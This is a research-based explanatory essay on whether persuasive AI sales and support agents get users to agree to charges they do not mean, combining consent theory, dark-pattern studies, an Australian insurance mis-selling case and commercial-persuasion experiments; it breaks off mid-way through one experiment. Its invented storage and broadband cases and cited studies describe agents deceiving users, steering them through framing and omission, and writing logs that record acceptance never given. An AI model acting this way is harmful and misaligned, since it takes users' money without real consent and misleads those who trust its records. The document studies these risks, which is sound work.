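# Can persuasive AI agents get users to agree to things they do not mean to agree to?

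## What does it mean to agree to something without meaning to?

Conversational agents are AI systems that talk with people by text or voice. Many businesses now let them recommend products, take orders and start payments as well as answer questions, so a typed "ok" or a spoken "yes" to an agent can create a contract or charge a card. Contract law, consumer protection and the philosophy of consent all address whether the person meant to agree, and all long predate these agents.

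In an invented example, a woman's phone has stopped backing up her photos. She opens the storage company's support chat, where a chatbot tells her that her free space has run out and asks, "Shall I sort that out for you?" She types "ok", thinking she is asking for a repair, and goes back to making dinner. The chatbot moves her to a plan at $9.99 a month, charges a card she saved two years earlier for something else, and logs her reply as acceptance. She finds the charge three weeks later.

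The chatbot here is the conversational agent, and the storage company is its deployer, the business that puts the agent in front of users and sets its instructions. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does as it would be for an employee's actions, even if another firm built the agent. The business also has to consider how the agent will obtain any consent that consumer law requires. A fraudster with no storage to sell could run the same chat behind a copied logo. Such a person is an attacker, someone who uses a conversational agent to defraud the person it talks to. An AI that accepts terms on behalf of its own user raises a different problem, delegated authority, which Rida's *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (2025)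 examines under the European law of agency.

### The outward sign and the inward willingness

Assent is an outward sign of agreement, such as a click, a typed reply or a spoken yes. Consent is the willingness behind it, which includes some understanding of what one is agreeing to. In everyday speech people use "consent" for both, as do many lawyers. In the storage case, there is a record of the user's assent, but the user did not consent to a monthly charge.

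Philosophers dispute whether consent is only a mental state or must also be communicated. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that the outward sign is only evidence of it. The rival view, as Renzo (2022) describes it in *Defective Normative Powers*, also requires behaviour that communicates this state, or at least an attempt to communicate it. On either view, saying "ok" without being willing is not consent.

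Law and payment systems act on the sign of agreement mostly because the other party can see nothing else. Renzo points out that consent serves the person who receives it as well as the person who gives it. Someone who takes your money for a pizza needs to know whether you agreed, and if your agreement were only a private thought, the seller could avoid wronging you only by never selling anything. American contract law is similar. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary that Open Casebook's *Assent* reprints, a party's conduct "may manifest assent even though he does not in fact assent". A bank or card network can see even less than a seller, because it receives an instruction and some credentials, and neither shows what the customer thought the conversation was about.

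The two sides can disagree about this in good faith. Bagchi (2024), in *Consent and Disagreement*, argues that people fall back on whichever idea of consent they have the facts to apply. Here, the woman knows she was thinking about her photos, while the company has a log with "ok" in it. Bagchi bases this claim on an analogy with psychological research on snap judgements of probability. It fits the storage case well, but it is a hypothesis about moral reasoning and is not based on experiments on contracts. The case for trusting outward signs is strongest when the party relying on them did not help produce them, so a deployer that worded the question to make "ok" an easy answer has a much weaker claim to have been misled by it.

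### Four ways a yes can fail to be meant

Unmeant consent is agreement that does not match what the person understood or freely wanted when giving it. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that the only things a person must understand to give valid consent are that she is giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. This test does not cover whether she consented freely.

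Consent is *unnoticed* when the person did not know that their reply counted as agreement. For example, a hotel guest signs a screen at check-in to confirm her arrival, not knowing that her signature also accepts a nightly charge for breakfast. In an extreme case from Millum and Bromwich, Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough and says yes. In their view, he has given no consent at all, rather than defective consent.

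Consent is *misunderstood* when a person knows she is agreeing but is wrong about the terms, as when she signs a twelve-month gym contract thinking it lasts one month. Not every mistake matters. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, and he pictures a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, she has still told him what he needed to know. But a patient who agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood, thinking she means to sketch it, has not given permission for a needle. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the two sides must share an understanding of how their rights against each other are about to change. For a purchase, that would include the price, the length of the commitment and the thing sold, but not the colour of the app.

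Someone who gives a *pressured* yes may understand everything they are agreeing to. A homeowner, for example, signs for new windows at ten at night because the salesman will not leave. Ethicists disagree about how much pressure invalidates consent. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) describes a Hare Krishna member who hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. She donates although she has no interest in the cause. Mandava and Millum think he has wronged her but that her consent is valid, because she knew what he was asking and could have walked on. They think consent fails when the person has no reasonable alternative, as when a robber has a gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) records a stricter view, widely held among medical ethicists, that manipulation as such undermines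 consent. Assessing a pressured yes therefore requires judging how much pressure is too much, which is unnecessary when the person did not notice they were agreeing at all.

Last, there is consent *never given*, where the agreement exists only in the record. For example, a phone company's file shows that a customer accepted handset insurance during a call in which nobody mentioned insurance. Strictly, the customer did not assent at all, but the file looks exactly as it would if they had.

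The storage case could be any of the four, depending on facts that a log may not record. If the woman took "sort that out" to mean a repair, she never noticed that she was buying something. If she realised it was an upgrade but assumed it was free, she misunderstood. If the chatbot had warned her that her photos would vanish within the hour, the problem would be pressure, and possibly a lie as well. And if she had closed the window without answering, the "acceptance" would exist only in the company's database.

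### Regret is something else

Suppose instead that the chatbot had stated the price and she had wanted the space, but by spring she thought the plan was a waste of money. She would regret buying it, but she would still have meant to buy it, because that depends on what she understood and wanted when she agreed.

The line between regretting an agreement and misunderstanding it is not always clear. Bagchi opens with Christopher Martorella, who agreed in November 2019 to buy a property under a contract with no financing condition. The pandemic delayed the mortgage, and then his wife, who had applied for it, was hospitalized with COVID-19. The sellers had already granted one postponement and would not grant another without a larger deposit. Martorella missed the closing date and lost more than $180,000, and a Massachusetts court sided with the sellers. Nobody had tricked him and he had not misread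 the contract, but he did not believe that he had promised to buy *whatever happened*. Bagchi treats this as a dispute about the scope of his consent. Some disputes with conversational agents will be similar, with customers who feel cheated even though nobody behaved deceptively.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), by a group working mainly at Google DeepMind, gives the most useful definitions of these terms for AI. It separates persuasion from two other kinds of influence: coercion, which works through threats or other irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist, and it can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion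 gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

| Form of influence | How it works | What the storage chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives true and relevant reasons | "You add about 2 GB of photos a month. This plan holds 200 GB and costs $9.99 a month." |
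| Manipulation without deception | Plays on a feeling or bias | "Imagine how your daughter would feel if her baby pictures weren't safe." |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | "We delete unprotected photos tonight." (The company does no such thing.) |
| Coercion | Threatens to make the person worse off | "Upgrade now or we will erase the photos you have already stored." |

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. They add that an argument does not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow its language or technical vocabulary, which matters for any agent that recites its terms in legal jargon.

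Two years later, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restated the scheme for use in experiments. It keeps manipulation as a subset of persuasion and distinguishes it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are laid out. It also describes manipulation as *deliberately* getting around someone's capacity to reason. The 2024 definition of manipulative outputs does not include that word, and it is better suited to the question of unmeant consent because the user's understanding suffers in the same way whether or not anyone planned it. A model can produce guilt or fear without anyone asking it to. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal on public policy topics but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, 8.8% of its responses still contained at least one.

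Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the proposed definitions into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging, for instance, can be manipulative but is hardly hidden, and dressing well for an interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, though few would call it manipulative. A working definition is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons, though this leaves some hard cases.

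Persuasion alone does not make consent defective, however effective it is. In Mandava and Millum's example, Elizabeth wants Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run and reminds him that the marathon he signed up for is a month away. She changes his mind by connecting the run to something he already wanted. He can check her reasoning and refuse, and if he goes, he goes for his own reasons. If persuasion invalidated consent, nobody could validly buy anything on good advice. The same holds for an agent that argues better than any shop assistant, provided that the information it gives the customer is true, relevant and fairly chosen. The selection matters because an agent can steer a customer with only true statements by leaving out the cheaper plan.

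A bad result also does not show that the persuasion was improper. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation does to a person's decision-making, from outcome harm, which can also follow from honest reasons. For example, someone might talk you into giving a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows the child is allergic to it. Unmeant consent closely resembles process harm, and a person can suffer it even when the plan turns out to be good value.

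### Dark patterns, drawn and spoken

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they did not intend. The term was originally used for screen interfaces, with features such as pre-ticked boxes and buried opt-outs. An influential definition from the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz covers interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them, or make it hard for them to express their actual preferences. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models, which can steer people through tone, flattery and framing rather than layout. It drops the requirement that anyone intended the effect, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a pattern was designed or emerged in training.

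A pre-ticked box is the same for every visitor, and an investigator can photograph it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) points out that manipulative patterns in conversation can take shape during the exchange, adapt to the user and appear among helpful replies. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI whose script called for manipulative turns, and 80% of them flagged none. Human coders found that the generated conversations did not always contain the intended pattern, so some participants may have had little or no manipulation to flag. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that users will notice when a chat starts to steer them.

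### One system from question to record

Salespeople have always charmed and pressed their customers, but in a shop the advice, the order form and the till are usually separate, and each gives customers a moment to notice that they are about to spend money. An ordinary web checkout has a page with a price and a button. A conversational agent can answer the question, recommend the product, ask for agreement, interpret the reply and record it, all in one text box where "ok" has so far meant only "go on". If there is a dispute, the deployer's evidence is a record made by the same system.

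El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why generative AI changes the risk: it can adjust its approach to each reply, long exchanges let influence build in steps too small to notice, and there are too many conversations for people to review. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) found businesses already using agents for customer service, refunds and sales, mostly on narrow tasks and often with a human available to take over. It warned that finer personalisation could make steering harder for consumers to see and let dark patterns spread at scale.

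AI agents can persuade people on a large scale because each extra conversation costs very little, whereas a call centre pays for every extra minute. If a badly worded offer misleads one user in a hundred into agreeing, an agent that makes the offer to a million people will get ten thousand agreements that users did not mean to give, and the deployer may never have read any of those chats.

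## How can a conversation produce a yes that the speaker does not mean?

Several ordinary turns in a conversation can together produce a yes that the speaker does not mean, even if none of them contains a lie and each would look harmless on its own.

In another invented example, Omar is moving flat and opens his broadband company's chat to ask whether his router will work at the new address. The company's AI agent also sells Mobile Backup, a mobile connection that takes over when the broadband fails. The service is free for the first month and then costs $12 a month, with a minimum term of a year.

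| What happens | What Omar takes it to mean | What the company's log records | Kind of unmeant consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar writes that he is moving on Friday and works from home, and asks about his router. | He is asking a technical question. | "Home move Friday. Works from home. Cannot lose service." | None |
| The agent tells him that the router will work and which cable to plug in first. | He has his answer, and it is a good one. | "Query resolved. Eligible for Mobile Backup." | None |
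| The agent asks whether he would like to be sure of staying online on moving day. He types "yes please". | He wants the move to go smoothly. | "Customer requested Mobile Backup." | Unnoticed |
| The agent tells him that Mobile Backup is now active, with nothing to pay today. He types "great, thanks". | The company is lending him a free backup for the move. | "Price disclosed. Customer accepted." | Misunderstood |
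| The agent sends an eleven-point checklist for the move and asks whether Friday morning suits him. The ninth point gives the monthly charge and the minimum term. He types "perfect". | He is confirming a time. | "Terms presented 14:07. Terms accepted 14:08." | Unnoticed |
| The agent wishes him luck and closes the chat. | The conversation is over. | "Customer authorised card ending 4471." | Never given |

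Everything the agent tells Omar is literally true, but "Nothing to pay today" leaves him with a false belief about the price, so it counts as deception under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The false statements are in the log, which Omar never sees. It records that he asked for Mobile Backup and authorised a card, but he did neither.

### From a helpful answer to a charge

The agent begins the sale by answering Omar's question correctly, which gives him a reason to trust its next suggestion. His question has also told the agent that he can't do without his connection. Chatbots also ask for such details directly. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, gives an example. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, and both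 chatbots asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. The report lists this as a dark pattern because it draws out more information than people meant to share, but it also accepts that such questions can help. A good shop assistant would ask them too. The budget question is more worrying when the chatbot also has something to sell.

Next, the agent asks a question that almost anyone would answer with a yes. "Would you like to be sure of staying online?" is about a goal, and Omar agrees with it. The log records his answer as a request for a product. Some existing interfaces also label an action with words that do not describe it. Joshi and colleagues show a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. A large black button reads "Keep chatting", while the way out is a faint line of text reading "This was helpful". Little is at stake there, but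 the same wording next to a purchase would matter a good deal. Advertisers can also supply the question. Shi and colleagues cite reports of conversational search services piloting "sponsored follow-up questions". A user who picks one may think they are pursuing their own enquiry.

Omar receives the terms separately from the question he is answering. In a chat, the price can be in the middle of a long message that ends with a question about something else, and people tend to answer the question at the end. Each new message then pushes the terms further up the screen. A caller on the phone is even less likely to catch them, because he can't scroll back.

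Typing in a card number would have given Omar one more chance to notice, but the company already has his card details and can charge him without asking for them. American telephone-sales rules call such details "preacquired account information."

Finally, the log records the yes but little of the conversation around it. If Omar complains in three months, an employee will find "Terms accepted 14:08". A full transcript would show that he was answering a question about Friday morning, but a summary would not, especially one the agent wrote itself.

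Language models can change people's meaning when they rewrite text. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, and used three of those models to mark the answers. One pattern was "sneaking", defined as changing the sense of a user's text while summarising or rephrasing it. It appeared in an average of 79% of the relevant conversations, from 52% for GPT-4o to 94% for two Gemini models. DarkBench did not test what sneaking usually means in interface design, which is slipping an extra item into someone's basket. The 79% figure is also not a rate for everyday use, since the prompts were adversarial and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's paraphrase of a customer's reply as proof of what the customer agreed to.

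### Patterns that nobody drew

The CDT report lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots. Its researchers collected patterns from earlier studies of websites, games, robots and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The list gives little information about how common each pattern is. Many of the patterns concern privacy or time spent chatting. The report groups them by type of risk, but those most relevant to agreement can also be sorted by the kind of unintended consent they would tend to produce.

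| Pattern | How it could produce a yes | Likely kind | Example in the CDT report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky purchases | Adds an item or subscription without a clear act by the user | Unnoticed or never given | None in the strict sense, because the chatbots did not control a user's basket |
| Reduced friction | Makes one answer much easier to give than the other | Unnoticed | ChatGPT's break reminder |
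| Selective framing | Stresses some facts and leaves out others | Misunderstood | One-sided answers, though not in a sale |
| Price comparison prevention | Bundles features so that prices are hard to compare | Misunderstood | None; the report calls it a theoretical risk |
| Bait and switch | Offers one thing and then delivers less or asks for money | Misunderstood | The companion app Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he or she could not view without upgrading |
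| Playing on emotions | Makes refusal feel unkind or shameful | Pressured | Companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave |
| Payment to avoid negative consequences | Charges people to keep something they already have | Pressured | None observed |

The chatbots in the report could recommend a product but could not put it in a basket, so sneaky purchases in the strict sense were not yet possible. An agent like Omar's can place the order, which removes that obstacle.

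A lawyer can review a pre-ticked box before launch, but an agent writes its question to Omar during the conversation, so nobody at the company can review the exact wording first. An investigator who repeats the conversation may get a different question, and Joshi and colleagues warn that their own examples may not reproduce.

An agent can also tailor its question to the person. It asks Omar about staying online because he said that he works from home. It might ask a customer who mentioned a sick parent about being reachable in an emergency. The CDT report includes two such patterns: adapting emotional appeals to a user's past conversations, and picking moments when the user is vulnerable. The report found no evidence of companies using the second. Good sales advice also adapts an offer to someone's needs, so adaptation alone is not a sign of manipulation.

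A pattern is also harder to ignore when it is surrounded by real help. People learn to skip banner advertisements and lose nothing, but Omar cannot skip the agent's messages because they also contain the instructions he came for. Ten of the eleven points on his checklist are useful, so he has reason to skim the list with some confidence.

Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with two versions of a chatbot's reply, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern, and asked which they preferred, what they noticed and who was responsible. Participants readily objected to a chatbot that claimed false authority, pushed a commercial agenda or pried into private matters. They often missed or excused flattery, politeness and excessive length, which they regarded as normal for a chatbot. They did so more often when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on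 the AI and doubted their own judgement. Some participants recognised a dark pattern but liked it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

We cannot estimate how many customers would miss a pattern in a live chat from a study of 34 people reading prepared scenarios. But the participants had an advantage over Omar, because they could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one. His conversation also has most of the features that made patterns hard to spot, since he is busy with a task, the agent knows more about routers than he does, and it sounds like any polite assistant. We should not assume that he could have protected himself by paying more attention.

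### Why people say yes when they would rather not

People can notice a request and still find it hard to refuse. Sommers and Bohns tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). An experimenter asked participants in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search while the participants waited in another room. Of 103 people, 100 did so. In a separate group that only heard the situation described, most thought a reasonable person would refuse. This group also expected to feel freer to refuse than the people who faced the request reported feeling.

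In a second experiment, the researchers explicitly told people that they could say no. This did not significantly reduce compliance, and it did not make people feel freer. Criminal Legal News' *It’s Time to Reconsider Consent Searches* reports that 86% and 88% of the two forecasting groups expected a refusal, while 97% and 90% of the people who received the request complied. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information. Refusing someone to their face is just as awkward when you know you have the right to do it.

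People also agree to police searches at high rates outside the laboratory. EFF, an American digital-rights group, cites statistics on Illinois traffic stops from 2015 to 2018 in which about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers agreed to a search. A follow-up study, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), extended the comparison between predicted and actual compliance to other types of search, consequences and groups of people. A police officer has powers that no sales agent has, so the rates of agreement do not apply to shopping. The gap between prediction and behaviour is more relevant. A manager, judge or arbitrator who reads a chat log afterwards is in the same position as the people who made the predictions, and may too easily conclude that the customer could simply have said no.

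In the phone experiments, people said yes under pressure to a request they understood. In other conversations, "yes" does not answer the request at all. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Select AFSL Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia examined recorded calls in which agents sold life, funeral and accident insurance. The case concerned 14 customers, ten of them Indigenous. According to ASIC, the financial regulator that brought the case, some of the customers did not know they had bought insurance.

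One of the customers was David Mirrawana, an Aboriginal man of about 68 who lived in Maningrida, a remote community in the Northern Territory. English is at least his ninth language. When a salesman named Patrick Hoey rang him in March 2015, Mirrawana told him that a cyclone was heading for the town and that Hoey was speaking too fast for him. Hoey slowed down, then sped up again. He quoted a premium of $66.63 a fortnight, and Mirrawana answered "Yeah, yeah", thinking that the company would pay him that amount. Near the end, Hoey asked whether he was happy and had understood everything. Mirrawana said "No worries". Hoey asked whether that was "a clear yes", and Mirrawana replied "All clear", adding that he had got "all the key".

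Diana Eades, a sociolinguist who gave expert evidence, explained such answers as *gratuitous concurrence*, which means saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with it, and sometimes without understanding it. Observers have long recognised it as common in conversations between Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal Australians, particularly in institutional settings. The speaker may want to be polite, to cooperate or to keep the conversation moving, but the listener hears agreement. Eades thought that "All clear" was probably an echo of words Mirrawana had just heard. She also thought that legal language made such answers more likely, as did the questions the company asked at the end to check consent, about whether the customer had understood everything and whether the answer was "a clear yes".

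The judge accepted Eades's evidence. The companies argued that their agents did not know about gratuitous concurrence and that customers could always have hung up. The judge replied that in some calls any reasonable person, with or without knowledge of linguistics, would have known that the customer did not understand. She added that some of the yeses did not reflect agreement to the offer. She rejected the suggestion that the case treated all Indigenous people as vulnerable, because it rested on each customer's circumstances and on the recordings.

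The recordings mattered because a short extract could make the same call look quite different. The law required a disclosure statement before the sale. Hoey told Mirrawana to listen to it, and Mirrawana said "Right, right". Hoey then played a fast recording full of terms such as "ombudsman" and "inflation". Afterwards he asked whether Mirrawana had "received that message okay", and Mirrawana said "Yeah". The companies presented these replies as consent to receiving the statement by phone. In the judge's view, they were at best acknowledgements, and Hoey had never asked whether Mirrawana understood the recording. An automated log could easily have recorded the replies as "disclosure accepted" and "disclosure confirmed". In another call, a sales agent claimed that two customers had said they were "really happy" with a quote. The companies admitted that neither customer had said this.

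### Do people treat machines the same way?

Both bodies of evidence come from interactions between people. If people comply because refusing someone face to face is awkward, they should comply less with a chatbot. Omar can close the window without offending anyone, or take ten minutes to reply. A voice agent removes some of that freedom, because silence on a call is uncomfortable and callers expect to answer promptly.

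However, people often respond socially to systems they know are machines. Joshi and colleagues cite decades of research on this in human-computer interaction, and a newer study of companion chatbots by De Freitas and colleagues. When users tried to end a conversation, the chatbots appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out in 37% of cases, and these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Kran and colleagues cite studies in which human-like features made people more likely to follow a system's recommendations. But these findings do not establish that a customer-service agent could obtain the compliance that Sommers and Bohns saw with a human experimenter. Staying in a chat for a few more messages is a much smaller commitment than buying a year's subscription, and users of companion apps may be unusually attached to the system.

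Gratuitous concurrence may carry over more readily to conversations with machines, because it does not depend on fear of the other person's disapproval. A customer who is tired, hard of hearing or working in a second language still needs a way to keep a conversation going, and saying "ok" does that with a machine as well as with a person. This is an inference from how such replies work, and Eades's evidence concerned particular Aboriginal speakers, not customers in general. An agent could also miss warning signs that a careful human would catch. Eades spoke of "many, many red flags" in the calls, such as answers that did not fit the question. A system that only sorts replies into yes and no would count "All clear" as a yes and continue.

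### How it happens without anyone intending it

Hoey heard the customer's answers, but in Omar's case there may be no person who heard his answers or wanted to deceive him. Dark patterns in chatbots can emerge without anyone designing them, but Joshi and colleagues note that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that companies' design choices still matter.

One of those choices is the system prompt, the instructions that a deployer gives an agent and that users normally do not see. Suppose that Omar's company wrote, "Offer Mobile Backup to customers who work from home" and "Complete the order in the chat where possible", both of which are ordinary sales practice, and that its order form has only two settings, accepted and declined. Omar types "yes please" to a question about moving day, meaning that he wants the move to go smoothly. The form cannot record that, and "declined"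 is plainly wrong, so the agent selects "accepted". Omar now has a subscription that he did not know about, because of three decisions that each looked reasonable and may have been made by different teams.

Outsiders have trouble finding such causes. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts behind commercial chatbots, so DarkBench tests the underlying models without them. It also tests for "brand bias", the tendency to favour the developer's own company or products, for example when a Meta model ranks Meta's chatbot above its rivals. Brand bias appeared in 29% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. A test of outputs cannot show whether anyone designed this favouritism, although Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model could also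 have picked it up from training text that mentions its developer often, and the effect on a customer who wants neutral advice would be the same.

Training can push in the same direction even when developers want to make an assistant more helpful. Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Joshi and colleagues cite research by Liang and colleagues suggesting that this method can encourage a model to recommend a product warmly even when the model has negative or uncertain information about it. Shi and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to flatter, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Krauß and colleagues in which ChatGPT, when asked to design web pages, added deceptive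 elements that nobody had requested.

Training an agent directly on sales would carry a more obvious risk. If each completed order counts as a success, the agent gets the same reward whether the customer understood the offer or thought he was confirming a time. Training will favour whatever wording produces more orders, and vague questions may well produce more than clear ones, so the agent could learn to be vague without anyone intending it. The reward would distinguish between the two customers only if the company also measured whether they understood the offer and rewarded that.

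Select's call centre had a human version of this problem. Its compliance manual told agents that selling insurance to people who could not speak English was a prime example of unconscionable conduct, and it required a follow-up call after every sale to an Indigenous customer. But the company also ran sales contests with a cruise and a Vespa scooter as prizes. Hoey was competing for both when he rang Mirrawana, and he won the scooter. Questioned by the companies' lawyer, he agreed that he knew what unconscionable conduct was, but said that other factors came into play "when it comes to the incentives". ASIC's *Select AFSL, related companies and managing director penalised a combined $13.6 million* (2023) records that the court fined the three companies A$13.5 million and their director A$100,000. The manual did not stop the sale, and a system prompt that tells an AI agent never to mislead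 customers may do no better if the agent's training has rewarded every yes. The parallel is not exact, because Select's management set up the contests and Hoey described a hard-selling culture "enforced from the top down".

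## How far do AI agents move people to spend or commit money?

Omar's chat is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often agents get customers to agree to things they don't mean to. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents try to change what people choose, pay or promise. The agents strongly influenced which product people picked, but their effect on whether people committed any money was smaller and depended on the subject.

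### Steering a choice of book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so anyone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

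One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first. The other four groups chatted with an AI agent running on one of five leading models. In one of these four, the agent showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the agent had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. Participants in one of these three groups also saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on those books. In another, the agent also had instructions to hide its intent.

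| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
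| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference to what people picked. Instructing the agent to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored books picked, from 22.4% in the search group to 61.2%. If the persuasion group would otherwise have chosen as the search group did, the agent changed the choice of about 39 people in every hundred. The five models did not differ significantly, so a deployer could get a similar effect from any of them by adding an instruction to the system prompt.

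The warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may help more than this result suggests. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026 and the other three in January, so these comparisons are between two batches of recruits. More than half of the people who were warned and could see the labels still picked a sponsored book.

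Most participants did not notice the steering. Those who did were usually right about which books the agent was promoting. In the ordinary persuasion version, 80% of the titles they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues also calculated a combined score, in which anyone who noticed nothing counts as zero. It was 17.9% for ordinary persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealment, compared with about 3% when the sponsored titles were simply placed first. The score with labels is surprisingly low, given that those participants could see on the screen which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a chatbot which openly promotes a book is not biased, in which case the question did not fully measure what they had noticed.

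The agents praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but they seem to have persuaded people mainly by how they described the other books. They added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave unsponsored books only a flat line or two, while descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two habits were the best predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book, followed by tying the book to the person's stated tastes. The agents chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations do not prove that the tactics caused the choices. The agents rarely made plainly false claims in favour of a book.

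### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Everyone in this experiment had to pick a book, so the agent could influence which book they got but not whether they got one. The researchers therefore added a choice closer to spending, in which participants could keep the book or give it up for $1 in cash. In each version, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and no two versions differed significantly.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents really convinced people. If people had merely given in to the chatbot, they should have swapped the book for money more readily than people who had used the search page, but they did not. This is a fair point, but most participants cared very little about the book they had picked. More than 60% of people in every version preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash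 when offered $2. The experiment therefore cannot show how easily an agent would steer people with their own money at stake.

The researchers had predicted that people who used the chatbot would be more likely to keep their book than people who searched, but they did not find this. People who used the chatbot rated the experience more highly but were no more confident that the book suited them.

The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship, showed them which books it covered, and offered the dollar again. In the ordinary persuasion version, 152 of 404 people had kept their book. After the disclosure, 26 of them switched to the dollar and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. That left 21 fewer keepers, a fall of 5.2 percentage points, or about one keeper in seven. The falls in the labelled and concealed versions were almost the same, at 5.0 and 5.2 points. In the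 search version, 133 of 402 people had kept their book. Ten of them switched to the dollar and 5 people switched the other way, a fall of 1.2 points, or about one keeper in 27.

At least some of the one in seven people who changed their minds did so out of annoyance, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of unmeant consent, even though these people had learned something the agent had not told them. When the agent put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, it hardly affected what people picked, yet the share who kept a sponsored book still fell by 3.2 points, or about one in nine. Few of those people can have been undoing a choice that the chatbot had made for them. Participants who had known about the sponsorship from the start, because the books were labelled, reversed their decisions just as often as people who had not. Salvi and colleagues describe the reversals as a reaction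 against manipulation, and the explanation that participants read presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

The figure could also be too low. The second offer was again the book or a dollar, so someone who now wanted a different book could not get it. And the people counted as keeping their book include some who had picked unsponsored books and had no particular reason to reconsider.

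A more basic problem with using the one-in-seven figure is that participants already knew which book they were getting and that it was free. They learned afterwards only why the agent had recommended it. On Millum and Bromwich's account, they had understood what they were agreeing to, even if the agent had manipulated them into wanting it. The figure is better read as the share of keepers who disliked the steering enough to give up the book.

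### Staking money after a chat

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people would commit money in line with a view that a chatbot had argued for. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbot. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these chat participants. With the other half, it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures roughly how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided information.

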